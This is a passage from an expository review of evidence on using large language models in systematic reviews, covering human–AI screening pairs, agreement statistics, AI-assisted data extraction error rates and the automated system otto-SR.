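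Reviewers paired with DistillerAI found 78% of the eligible trials, the same percentage as reviewers working alone. When each team's trials are counted separately, the pairs missed 31 of 144 and the lone reviewers missed 32. DistillerAI found only 14% by itself, so it could add little to what the reviewers found.

LLMs find far more eligible studies, but this does not yet show how well human–LLM pairs perform. Sanghera and colleagues tested such pairs on 800 records from their 23 Cochrane reviews, using the reviews' final lists of included studies as the reference standard. Three researchers who rescreened the records found between 72% and 78% of the eligible ones. Under the either-includes rule, six human–LLM pairs found them all. Even in the most precise of these pairs, more than half of the records kept were ineligible. That pair used GPT-3.5 with a prompt so inclusive that the model found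 every eligible record on its own, so the human could not add any.

About a third of those 800 records were eligible, because the researchers had chosen them to make prompts easier to compare. They also ran models and pairs of models on 119,695 records from the full searches, but it was not feasible to have people screen that many again. They therefore tested human–LLM pairs only on the 800 records, an artificially easy mixture.

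Kuang, Mendes Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Integration of AI in a Complex Systematic Literature Review*, report better results for a human paired with AI. The team, from the health research company IQVIA, refined a GPT-4 prompt on 30 references, then used it to screen 862 titles and abstracts. They used two humans' decisions as the reference standard. GPT-4 alone found about 90% of the eligible records, while an independent human and GPT-4 together found 98%, with a specificity of 93%.

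The human–AI pair's decisions differed from the reference standard on about 51 records. Closer inspection showed that 18 of these, about a third, were errors by the two humans who set the standard, which is a good reason to distrust small differences between human pairs and human–AI pairs.

*Human, AI, or Both?* (Younan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The team screened 4,252 records three ways and had a human adjudicate afterwards. Two humans found 64.8% of the eligible records, AI alone found 39.4%, and the human–AI pair found 14.3%. All three methods had specificities above 99%.

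A genuine second reviewer is unlikely to have produced that result, because under the either-includes rule, adding a human cannot lower sensitivity below what the same AI achieves alone. The arrangement must have used a stricter rule or a different set-up for the AI, but Younan and colleagues name neither the rule nor the model. They report that the human–AI arrangement took 9 to 15 seconds per abstract, compared with about a minute for two humans, so the human probably did not read every abstract independently. The study shows that "human plus AI" can describe an arrangement much worse than either one alone, but it is weak evidence against an AI that screens everything in parallel with a person.

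### Full texts

Full-text screening differs from abstract screening because the reviewer has the information that an abstract leaves out, but has to find it in a long article. It is also usually the last decision about whether to include a study, so a wrong exclusion is harder to correct.

In the full-text part of their study, Kuang and colleagues had GPT-4 screen 204 reports. Alone, GPT-4 found 78% of the eligible studies, and 96% of the studies it included were eligible. Paired with an independent human reviewer, it found 100% of the eligible studies, and 97% of the studies the pair included were eligible.

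These figures show that a human can make up for an AI that misses more than a fifth of the eligible studies. But the AI may have contributed nothing, since a human who found every eligible study alone would also have brought the pair to 100%. Kuang and colleagues tested a single human reviewer too, but they don't report the results. They also don't say whether the human in the pair was one of the two people whose decisions formed the reference standard. If so, that reviewer was judged partly against their own decisions.

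Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, used GPT-5 alongside two human reviewers instead of replacing one of them. They screened 251 full texts for three orthopaedic reviews, on shoulder surgery in patients who were still growing, elbow fractures in children, and infections after ankle replacement. A senior author settled every disagreement between the two humans or between them and GPT-5. The final lists contained 39 eligible studies.

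The two humans disagreed about seven reports, and GPT-5 gave the right answer on all seven. On another seven, the humans agreed with each other but not with GPT-5. The senior author decided that the humans were wrong about four of these and GPT-5 about three. One of the four was an eligible study of ankle replacement that both humans had excluded. The humans had wrongly included the other three, one of which had 19-year-old patients in a review limited to under-18s. GPT-5 had wrongly excluded two studies and wrongly included one.

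As a third reviewer, GPT-5 recovered one eligible study in 39 and removed three ineligible ones, while requiring seven extra decisions by the senior author. That is worth the extra work, particularly in a review with only 15 eligible studies, where one more can change a meta-analysis.

Both humans included the two studies that GPT-5 missed. If GPT-5 had replaced either human, the new pair would have disagreed about those studies and sent them to the senior author. If the senior author had resolved every disagreement correctly, either human–AI pair would have found all 39 studies, compared with 38 for the two humans.

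The design made this outcome more likely, though. When all three reviewers agreed on a report, their decision counted as correct and nobody checked it. GPT-5 had also picked the 251 reports by screening 4,353 titles and abstracts, so any eligible study it rejected at that stage was missing from the test. If GPT-5 would misjudge an article's full text, it may well misjudge the abstract too.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

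Many evaluations report how often the AI and the human agree. Like the percentage of correct decisions, this is a poor guide because an AI that rejects nearly every record scores well when few records are eligible.

Cohen's kappa, the most common measure, tries to correct for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of records on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each includes a record. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

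Kappa's correction for chance agreement can make a model look useless even when it finds most eligible records. The small model trained by Yamoah and colleagues found 31 of the 34 eligible records and agreed with the human on 86.4% of all 8,277. But the human rejected almost every record and the model rejected most of them, so they would have agreed on about 85.8% by chance, and kappa was only 0.045.

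*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) uses Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa for this reason, because AC1's estimate of chance agreement depends less on how rare eligible records are. Yamoah and colleagues' model had an AC1 of 0.843, but a program that rejected all 8,277 records would have an AC1 of 0.996 and a kappa of 0. Kappa therefore undervalues the useful model, while AC1 ranks it below a program that finds no eligible studies. Neither measure gives a missed study more weight than an unnecessary inclusion.

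DistillerAI scored 0.85 on an adjusted version of kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers. In one of five teams, it found none of the 27 eligible trials but still agreed with the human reviewer on 90% of the abstracts.

This affects how to read a simulation in Tran (2026), *AI as a Second Reviewer*. Two of three trained reviewers had screened each of 2,879 abstracts for a finished scoping review (a broad survey of the research on a topic). Tran gave GPT-4o the same criteria and compared its decisions with the humans' final consensus. Kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 between GPT-4o and individual reviewers, compared with 0.30 to 0.55 between the humans. When GPT-4o replaced one of the human reviewers, the pair matched the consensus on more than 96% of abstracts.

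The 96% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because, if 100 of the abstracts were eligible, a pair that rejected everything would match the consensus on 96.5%. Tran's more useful result is that GPT-4o found 80% of the records the consensus included, somewhat below the 87% for single reviewers in the crowd trial. The simulated result also depends on how Tran assumed the pair would settle disagreements. If the original consensus settled them, the pair automatically got every disputed record right.

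High agreement can even be a bad sign, because two reviewers who miss the same study count as agreeing on it. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 agreed with the students on 74.0% of records, more often than the lead agreed with the students (72.8%) or with GPT-5.4 (71.2%). But GPT-5.4 and the students also missed 20 eligible records together, more than either of the other pairs. A team choosing a second reviewer should count the eligible studies that the candidate finds and the first reviewer misses, which none of these coefficients measures.

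### Low specificity and the pile of disagreements

Even a model with respectable specificity wrongly includes many records when nearly all of them are ineligible. Yamoah and colleagues' model correctly included 31 records and wrongly included 1,123. If it had been a second reviewer, it would have disagreed with the human on 1,126 records, and in all but three of those the model would have included a record that the human excluded. Settling 1,126 disagreements is still much less work than screening 8,277 records a second time.

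The proportion of eligible records matters as much as the model. In Sanghera and colleagues' 800-record set, 82% of the records GPT-4o included were eligible. In the full search results, only 4% were, even though the model's specificity was higher (95%, compared with 90%). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, precision fell from 93% to 10%. Someone who tests a model on a balanced sample will therefore greatly underestimate how many disagreements it will cause in a real review.

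A single misread criterion can cause most of an AI's screening errors. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) looked for studies carried out in the software industry among 445 papers on software testing. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as evidence that the study took place in industry. Accepting every paper that either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini included would have yielded 228 papers, while the human reviewer chose 33.

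They then added a third model and accepted only papers that all three included, which reduced the number to 43. That was reasonable for a quick summary of notable cases, but in a full systematic review it would make missing an eligible study more likely. A better fix would be to reword the criterion and rerun the model before anyone has to settle two hundred disagreements with the same cause.

### Sharply defined and conceptual questions

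Results depend heavily on the review's topic. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested GPT-4o on 11,939 records from a review of drugs that act on the dopamine system in people with anhedonia (an inability to feel pleasure), and on two later updates. They had refined the prompts on 1,045 other records from the same review. The model kept every study the review finally included.

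GPT-4o kept 58% to 100% of the records that human screeners had passed at the title and abstract stage, depending on the batch. The humans had sent forward doubtful records that turned out to be ineligible, so GPT-4o's stricter decisions missed none of the studies on the final list. It could therefore look like a poor second reviewer if scored against the humans' first decisions instead of that list.

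Abstracts of drug trials usually name the drug, the condition and the study design, so a screener can check the criteria one by one. Screeners for the gaze review had to judge whether a study treated gaze as carrying meaning between people. A paper could use eye tracking throughout and be irrelevant, or be eligible without mentioning the meaning of gaze. The lead and the students disagreed on more than a quarter of the records. GPT-5.4 missed 17% of the eligible ones, as did the humans, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the question itself.

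Mäntylä and colleagues looked at why models and humans disagree, using six software engineering reviews with over 1,000 papers. Sometimes the model and the human defined a term differently. One model did not count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, whereas the human counted any company that develops software. Other disagreements arose because the abstract left something out. For a review of women's participation in open-source projects, models rejected papers on why people disengage because the abstracts did not use words such as "participation". Models also misjudged topics. One included a study of diabetes management because the patients used open-source software to deliver insulin.

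An adjudicator can quickly correct a mistake about insulin. Disagreements over what a term covers are harder to resolve because the criteria may not settle them. Two human reviewers could easily have the same disagreement, but they would probably discuss it after the first fifty records and agree on a definition. A model working from a fixed prompt keeps applying the same interpretation until somebody notices.

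Newer models have not removed these differences between reviews. Huotala and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,726 records from 24 software engineering reviews. Working alone, the new models missed 59% of the records included in the reviews, compared with 49% for seven older models. Individually, the new models missed from 52% to 67%. Miss rates varied much more between reviews than between these models. When nine of the models screened all 34,528 records, they missed 18% of the eligible records in one review and 85% in another.

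Part of the problem is that some criteria depend on the year or place of publication, which an abstract seldom gives. But rewriting the criteria for seven difficult reviews helped only slightly. Huotala and colleagues also ran most of the new models at a low reasoning setting, because their earlier tests had shown little benefit from more reasoning.

Even if the reviewers' errors were independent, adding an AI that misses 59% of eligible studies would reduce a human's 13% miss rate only to about 8%, whereas adding a second human would reduce it to 1.7%. Newer models were not always better second reviewers. Claude Opus 4.7 made the fewest wrong inclusions per correct one but missed 62% of the eligible records, while the much older GPT-4o missed 36%. Because a person can overrule a wrong inclusion, GPT-4o would be the better choice, at least with the prompt used here.

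### The arguments for and against replacing a reviewer

Supporters of replacement argue that a model does not get tired, so it should miss different studies from a tired human. None of these tests measured fatigue, but in several, models caught human mistakes. GPT-5 found the ankle study that two people had excluded, and comparison with the human–GPT-4 pair's decisions revealed the 18 errors in Kuang and colleagues' reference standard. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 recovered 45 of the 54 eligible records the lead had missed.

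However, the model recovered only 36 of the students' 56. It did best when paired with the person who knew the subject. Teams that want to save work are likely to replace the less experienced reviewer, which is also the safer choice on this evidence. Leaving a junior reviewer and a model to screen a conceptual question is much riskier.

AI also catches human errors less often when two people have already settled their differences. Mäntylä and colleagues attributed only five of 108 disagreements to human error. In four of those, the humans had included a paper they should have excluded. In the fifth, a human had wrongly rejected a paper in a review that only one person had screened. This suggests that AI is more useful as an addition to one human than as a check on two.

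The first argument against replacement is that the tests were small. None of the three reviews that Vivekanantha and colleagues used had more than 15 eligible studies. In two of them, GPT-5 found 14 of 15, a sensitivity of 93%, but the confidence interval runs from 68% to almost 100%. GPT-5 could therefore be far better or far worse than the average human screener.

Several of the comparisons are also retrospective. Researchers combine a model's output with decisions that people made earlier, when they were paired with another human. Reviewers might read less carefully if they know a model is screening the same studies, and a retrospective comparison cannot detect that.

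The most serious objection is that human decisions usually form the reference standard, so no human–AI pair can beat the humans who set it. In the 23 reviews that Sanghera and colleagues studied, the original reviewers had a sensitivity of 100% by definition, while the three researchers who screened the records afresh found less than 80% of the included studies. Part of that gap reflects a real difference in performance, because the original reviewers knew their subject and had read the full texts.

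The same circularity can also help the AI. In the gaze review, two sets of human decisions and two models determined which full texts to retrieve. All four rejected 209 records, so nobody read those articles. A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. When the researchers looked at the 13 abstracts again, they judged 11 clearly irrelevant and decided the other two should have gone to full text. It is still unknown whether either was eligible.

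## Does one human plus AI extract data as well as two humans?

In the largest comparison so far, one human checking data that Claude had extracted made slightly fewer errors than a pair of humans, one of whom extracted the data while the other checked it. For outcome data, however, Cochrane requires two people to extract independently. Other studies have tested AI as the second of two extractors, but they scored only the AI's answers, not the combined result of a human and an AI.

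### One human checking Claude

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is a study within reviews, meaning that it compared methods inside ongoing systematic reviews. The six reviews covered subjects such as bereavement care, hospital-acquired infections and nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery. Together they supplied 63 studies and 9,341 data items, about 148 per study.

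Two teams extracted the same items. In the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another checked that they were complete and accurate, as Gartlehner (2024) explains in the talk *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. In the other team, Claude replaced the first person, using prompts that the team had written and refined, while the human checker's job stayed much the same. The reviews used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 and 2024.

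Adjudicators then compared the two sets of data without knowing which team had produced which. Where the sets differed, the first adjudicator checked the article, decided which team was wrong and rated the error's severity. A second adjudicator reviewed all the differences, and a third settled any dispute between the first two. The reference standard was the human team's data, corrected wherever the adjudicators found a mistake. The study's preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls this "enhanced human data extraction".

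If both teams recorded the same wrong value, there was no difference to investigate, and the error counted as a correct answer for both. Both methods are therefore probably less accurate than reported. The gap between them should still be about right, because each shared error would lower both scores equally.

The breakdown by type of error in the table comes from a later talk with the same title by Gartlehner (2025).

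| Share of data items | Claude, then human check | Human, then human check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The team using Claude got about three fewer items wrong per study than the team without it, and took a median of 41 minutes less. Major errors, which could lead to false conclusions if uncorrected, were about equally common, at roughly 234 items with Claude and 252 without. Fabricated data was the only type of error more common with Claude, and it remained after a human had checked the values.

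The difference in accuracy is less certain than the non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals (90.4% to 91.6% and 88.3% to 89.6%) suggest. The intervals are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, but items from the same article are not, because someone who mixes up two treatment groups can get dozens of entries wrong at once. More than a third of the items came from just seven studies of behavioural counselling.

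In interim results from the first two reviews, the topic seemed to affect error rates more than the method did. The AI-assisted team got 5.5% of items wrong in a review of children's mental health and 13.6% in a review of bereavement, compared with 6.5% and 15.4% for the human-only team. But the AI-assisted team made slightly more major errors in the bereavement review (3.9% against 3.4%).

The two teams' data agreed on 77.2% of items, and human extractors often agree with each other no more than that. In the review behind *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), trained people extracting data from papers on COVID-19 simulations agreed 74% of the time on average. Some of the differences between the two teams were not mistakes. Their error rates add up to 20.0%, but their data differed on 22.8% of items, so on at least 2.8% of items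 the data differed though neither team was wrong. In one case, the instructions did not say whether to extract results for everyone assigned to a treatment or only for those who followed it as planned, and the teams chose differently.

Gartlehner and colleagues list two limitations: judging agreement and severity is partly subjective, and they found it hard to track time consistently. In a talk, Gartlehner adds that a model may have seen the articles during training and partly memorized them, which would make its results look better than they would on unseen articles.

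Another limitation is that the study did not include independent extraction by two humans. In the earlier trial of human extractors, independent extraction beat checking by only about one percentage point, so a method with a two-point advantage over checking could also beat independent extraction. But error rates from different studies are hard to compare.

### AI as the second extractor

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, looked at replacing the second human reviewer with AI. They took ten articles from each of three finished reviews, on vegan diets, gut hormones in children with type 1 diabetes, and family doctors' information needs about type 2 diabetes. Two people had independently extracted the data for each review, and their agreed results were the reference standard.

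In July 2024, the researchers asked two AI tools three questions about each article. The tools were ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, and Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. The questions covered the study population, the study design and a "review-specific variable" needed for the review's main outcome.

Elicit gave all the relevant data in 80 of 90 answers and ChatGPT in 76. The published sensitivities are slightly higher (92% and 89%) because they include answers missing only one data point. By that measure, Elicit made no mistakes in 60 answers on population and study design, and ChatGPT made four. On the review-specific variable, Elicit got only 77% right and ChatGPT 80%.

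Seven of the 180 answers (4%) contained what Helms Andersen and colleagues call confabulations. Five of the seven, or about 3% of all answers, included values that appeared nowhere in the article. In the other two, one tool attached the wrong label to a real value, and the other tool did the right calculation with the wrong numbers.

The test left out two difficult tasks. In four cases the human extractors had read values off a graph, and the researchers did not expect the tools to do the same. Every question also had an answer in the article, so the study could not show whether a tool would report that information was missing.

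Helms Andersen and colleagues propose that one human and the AI extract the data separately, and that a second human settle only the differences. They want the human extraction to come first, to reduce the risk of made-up data entering the review. This still needs two people, but the second has much less to do. The proposal is plausible, but they tested only the tools, not the whole arrangement.

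The other main test of AI in this role is *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2025). Two researchers, working separately on different accounts, asked GPT-4o 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls, which produced 484 answers in total. They rated 92.4% of the answers correct and 5.2% false. The rest were incomplete or missing.

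The claim in the title depends on a rule the researchers set in advance. To qualify as a second reviewer, the model had to get at least 80% of items right and give false data on fewer than 10%. A model could pass while getting up to one item in five wrong or incomplete, so passing does not show that a review would be as accurate as with two humans. The two researchers who ran the model also rated its answers, knowing they came from ChatGPT.

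Jensen and colleagues compare GPT-4o's 5.2% with human error rates of 17.7% for one extractor and 14.5% for two. Mathes and colleagues seem to have used these human rates in the comparison they described inconsistently, since 17.7 is about 22% more than 14.5. If so, the "21.7%" was a relative difference, and independent extraction lowered the error rate by only about three percentage points. The "single" extractor in that comparison also had someone checking the work. The fairer figure for GPT-4o is 7.6%, which includes incomplete and missing answers, but it comes from different articles and questions than the human rates.

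### Which items go wrong?

AI is usually good at extracting facts that an article states once in a standard form, such as the country or the study design, but it is less reliable with results. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), GPT-4o extracted 81.6% of background data without errors, but only 64.4% of outcome data. Jensen and colleagues also got fewer correct answers about outcomes than about anything else. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a health economics case study, a quarter of the costs an AI tool extracted were wrong.

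In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* (2026), an AI tool extracted 23 kinds of data with an average accuracy of 92%, but accuracy varied widely by item. The tool was always right about the country and about participants' height and weight, but only 57.6% accurate on how long after a COVID-19 infection people had joined the study. A review of long-term symptoms would depend heavily on that item.

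Some of the difficulty comes from tables, where a number means little without its row and column headings. In Helms Andersen and colleagues' study, Elicit and ChatGPT both made mistakes on the same four items, all from tables. Elicit's other errors were also mostly in tables, but ChatGPT's were mostly in ordinary text.

Participant numbers can be hard to extract because articles often leave the reader to work them out. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* tested Claude in 2023 and found that 79 of its 98 errors concerned participant numbers. Of the 98 errors, 61 arose because Claude failed to infer something the article only implied.

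The most common error for both humans and AI is leaving out data. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini were usually right when they gave a value but often left out important information. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025), the tool's most frequent mistake was to write "not specified" when the article contained the information, particularly when the article gave a p-value instead of the effect size.

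When that tool entered incorrect data, it had usually taken a real number from elsewhere in the article, such as the number of participants at the start instead of at follow-up. People do this too. In an early test of Claude 2 that Gartlehner describes, a human had recorded 23 women in a placebo group as 39.6% of the group instead of 60.4%. The two percentages add up to 100, so the human had probably copied the men's percentage.

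Even papers about extraction contain such errors. In their abstract, Helms Andersen and colleagues give ChatGPT's sensitivity as 97% for population and 90% for study design, but the counts in their results show the reverse. In their published abstract, Gartlehner and colleagues report that 99.2% of the AI-assisted team's values were correct, compared with 98.9% of the human-only team's. Their preprint gives 98.9% for the AI-assisted team, which fits better with that team's higher rate of fabricated data.

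Calculations are harder to check because the result may not appear in the article. Suppose a trial reports a risk ratio of 0.80 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and the meta-analysis needs the standard error. The extractor should take the logarithms of the two limits, subtract one from the other and divide by 3.92, which gives 0.114. Someone who forgets the logarithms gets 0.092, which looks just as believable but would give the trial about 54% more weight. The checker has to redo the calculation to catch the mistake.

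AI is most likely to invent data when the article doesn't report what the form asks for. In Jensen and colleagues' study, 48 of the 242 items were missing from the articles, and GPT-4o gave false data more often on those items. The researchers had tried to prevent this by first asking it whether the study under review had collected the data.

Omissions and inventions therefore need different checks. To find an invented value, a checker can compare each completed entry with the passage it supposedly came from. *EviStreams* (2026) describes an extraction platform that speeds this up by displaying each value beside its supporting passage. An omission has no such passage, so the checker has to search the article itself, and fields marked "not reported" are a good place to start. A value in the wrong field needs a third check, because the number does appear in the article and only its heading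 there shows that it belongs elsewhere.

### How a wrong standard deviation changes a result

In the early test of Claude 2, the human extractors also recorded a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of the 11.1 in the article. The figure described how long patients had been ill, so it would not have entered a meta-analysis of treatment effects, but the same error in an outcome could change a review's conclusion.

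Imagine three trials of a painkiller, each with 50 people taking the drug and 50 taking a placebo. Pain is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation is 11.1 in every group. The drug reduces pain by 4 points more than placebo in the first trial and by 1 point more in each of the others. A standard meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise trials, using

weight = 1 / (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

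where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. With the correct data, all three trials have the same weight. The pooled benefit is 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 4.5. Because the interval includes zero, the review would report no clear benefit.

Now suppose the extractor copies every average correctly but types 1.1 instead of 11.1 for the drug group in the first trial. That trial now looks much more precise, and its share of the weight rises from a third to a half. The pooled benefit becomes 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.7, so the drug now seems to work.

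Copying a standard error in place of a standard deviation can do more damage, because the extractor will probably make the mistake for both groups. In the first trial, the standard error of each group's average is about 1.57. If someone entered that as the standard deviation for both groups, the trial would get 96% of the weight in an analysis that assumes the drug has the same true effect in all three trials.

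A second, separate extraction would probably expose the error, whereas a person checking a draft would have to notice it. A simple plausibility check would also help, since a standard deviation of 1.1 stands out when every other group's is about 11.

### Checking a draft or comparing two extractions

Comparing two separate extractions catches most mistakes if the extractors seldom make the same ones. In Helms Andersen and colleagues' study, Elicit, ChatGPT or both made a mistake on 20 of the 90 items. Both were wrong on four items, more than the one or two expected by chance, but they made the same mistake on only one, so comparing their answers would have flagged the other 19. Comparing a human's answers with an AI's might work equally well, but the study did not measure how often the two make the same mistake.

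The same model may make different mistakes when it repeats a task. In the Claude 2 test, the researchers ran the same prompts on the same ten articles four weeks later. The error rates were similar (3.7% and 3.1%), but only one item was wrong both times. This evidence is limited to about eleven errors across both runs, made by an old model on well-reported drug trials. In the screening test described earlier, GPT-5.4 mostly repeated its misses, so a second run may not expose a current model's extraction errors.

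The drawback of separate extraction is that somebody has to settle many differences. The two teams in Gartlehner and colleagues' study differed on about 34 items per study. If a human and an AI differed as often, the second person would have to look up nearly a quarter of the data, much of it because the form was vague. Better definitions would help, since *EviStreams* compared three families of models on four sets of clinical articles and found that how the team had defined each field affected quality far more than which model it used.

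Checking a draft avoids much of this work and may reduce omissions. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026), which covers the similar task of extracting data from patients' records, suggests that a person searching many notes under time pressure may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention, whereas a draft puts the relevant values in front of them. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the AI-assisted team missed slightly less data than the human-only team.

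When AI drafts the extraction, human reviewers can more easily accept a wrong value without looking closely. In *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* (2026), Elicit wrote the first draft, mainly using models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, and the human reviewers found discrepancies in only about 0.9% of fields. That rate could be low because the draft was excellent or because the reviewers overlooked some errors.

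Other teams have added AI without removing any human extraction. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer* (2026), two people extracted the data independently, then cross-checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This order is the safest but saves no work. By contrast, in *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination* (2026), a single human author made every extraction decision, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a checker. The author could not be swayed by an AI draft, but had no second person to settle disagreements with the model.

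None of these studies directly compared having a human check an AI's draft with having a human and an AI extract the data separately. When both extractors were human, the difference between the two methods was small, between one and three percentage points. It could be larger with AI if people trust its drafts more than a colleague's, or smaller if the draft helps them find data they would have missed.

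On present evidence, it makes sense to divide the work by type of data. A human can check an AI draft of study characteristics, because models make few errors there and a mistake seldom changes the result. For the numbers that go into a meta-analysis, a human and an AI should extract the data separately, and a second person should settle any differences. Cochrane makes the same distinction between outcome data and study characteristics.

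### Trials of newer models

The company Elicit cites a randomized noninferiority trial, which tests whether one method is worse than another by more than a set margin. According to the company, its tool invented data in 1.0% of 5,100 data points, about as often as experienced human reviewers. That would be a clear improvement on the 2024 version that Helms Andersen and colleagues tested. But the rate excludes omissions, and the company's reported 96% accuracy covers methods, participants and interventions, not outcomes.

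An independent test of a 2026 model is under way. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, describes a comparison of two teams on 100 randomized trials involving children in Canada. In one team, a human will extract the data and a second human will check them, while in the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 will extract the data and a human will check them. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after a week and a month, and test whether Claude can correct its own errors. They had published no results by early December 2026.

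The trial will show whether a newer model improves on the 91% accuracy in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, but it shares two of that study's limitations. The adjudicator will not check items on which both teams agree, so errors shared by both teams will again go unnoticed. Both teams will also use one extractor and one checker, so the trial will not show how a human and an AI compare with two humans when the members of each pair extract data independently.

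## What is lost when no human sees the records an AI rejects?

In triage, and when AI is the sole reviewer, nobody reads the titles and abstracts that the AI rejects. An eligible study among them is lost unless the team finds it another way, such as in a reference list. In tests of these roles, AI has missed anywhere from none to more than three quarters of the eligible studies. The share missed seems to depend as much on the review question as on the choice of model.

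### The case for letting AI screen alone

The strongest evidence comes from otto-SR, a system that Christian Cao of the University of Toronto developed with colleagues from Harvard Medical School and elsewhere. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen abstracts and then full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high to extract data. The team first posted its results in June 2025, in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, and the paper's latest version describes tests in four phases.

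The first phase compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five finished reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the studies those reviews had included, while the researchers found 81.7%. Specificity was almost the same (97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers). In the second phase, which covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR extracted 93.1% correctly and the researchers 79.7%.

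The third phase tested judgments about the risk of bias in 345 studies. Otto-SR agreed closely with the reference standard on randomized trials (0.98 on Gwet's AC2, a weighted version of AC1) and on observational studies (0.95), but less closely on studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

In the fourth phase, the team used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews with a total of 146,276 citations. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new analyses, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

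The human scores are the weakest part of the first phase. The researchers found 81.7% of eligible studies, which is low for a method meant to represent two human reviewers, since pairs of volunteers in the crowd trial found 97.5%. Part of the gap probably arises because the researchers had to keep a study after reading both its abstract and its full text. But they were also screening for other people's reviews, like the three researchers who rescreened records for Sanghera and colleagues and did no better. The first phase therefore shows that Otto-SR beat educated newcomers to the topic, but not how it would compare with the people who wrote the criteria.

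The fourth phase's results also cast doubt on the first phase's. If 12 Cochrane reviews lacked 50 of 114 eligible studies, the five reviews in the first phase probably lacked some too. In that case, 96.7% is otto-SR's share of the studies that earlier human teams had found, not of all eligible studies.

Some of the 50 extra studies, however, may have appeared after the Cochrane teams ran their searches, since the aim was to update the reviews as well as repeat them. The extra studies were also spread unevenly. The original abstract, reproduced in the otto-SR paper *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, gives a median of two per review, so six of the 12 reviews account for at most 12 extra studies and the other six for at least 38. A cluster in one review could mean that the Cochrane team screened carelessly, or that the otto-SR team read one of the criteria more broadly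 than the Cochrane team had.

Two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original Cochrane reviews. They decided which of otto-SR's extra inclusions were eligible, and the Cochrane reviews' lists of included studies showed which studies it had wrongly rejected. A team starting a new review without human screeners can check everything the AI includes, but without such a list it has no way to tell the wrong exclusions from the thousands of correct ones.

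Otto-SR wrongly excluded few studies, but apparently more than zero. The median was 0 per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. With 12 reviews, the usual method of calculating quartiles gives 0.25 only if three of them lost at least one study. Yet the project's summary page for *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) lists all 64 original studies as found, plus 54 new ones, which would total 118, not 114. If otto-SR found 114 studies and 54 were new, it found 60 of the original 64 and lost four, or about 6%. That would fit the quartile and would still be better than most single human screeners do.

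Without a human check, more extraction errors would remain. Extraction was 93.1% accurate, so about 310 of the 4,495 data points were wrong or missing, and nobody would correct them in a fully automated review.

The team's original abstract concluded that LLMs can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". The latest version omits both "autonomously" and "superhuman" and adds that two people verified the output behind the meta-analyses, although Cao still used "superhuman" in a conference abstract in May 2026. Academics at Oxford and Imperial College London who expect reviews to become nearly 20 times faster also call for human oversight, in a paper covered by Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (2026).

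Outside criticism has mainly been about access. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released otto-SR publicly as of 2026. The librarian who compiled the page had spoken to them and made suggestions, but could not assess the tool without access to it. The developers offered to share a test version when one was ready. They had been more open with an earlier screening study and made its materials freely available, according to University of Toronto's *Researchers use AI to speed reviews of existing evidence*.

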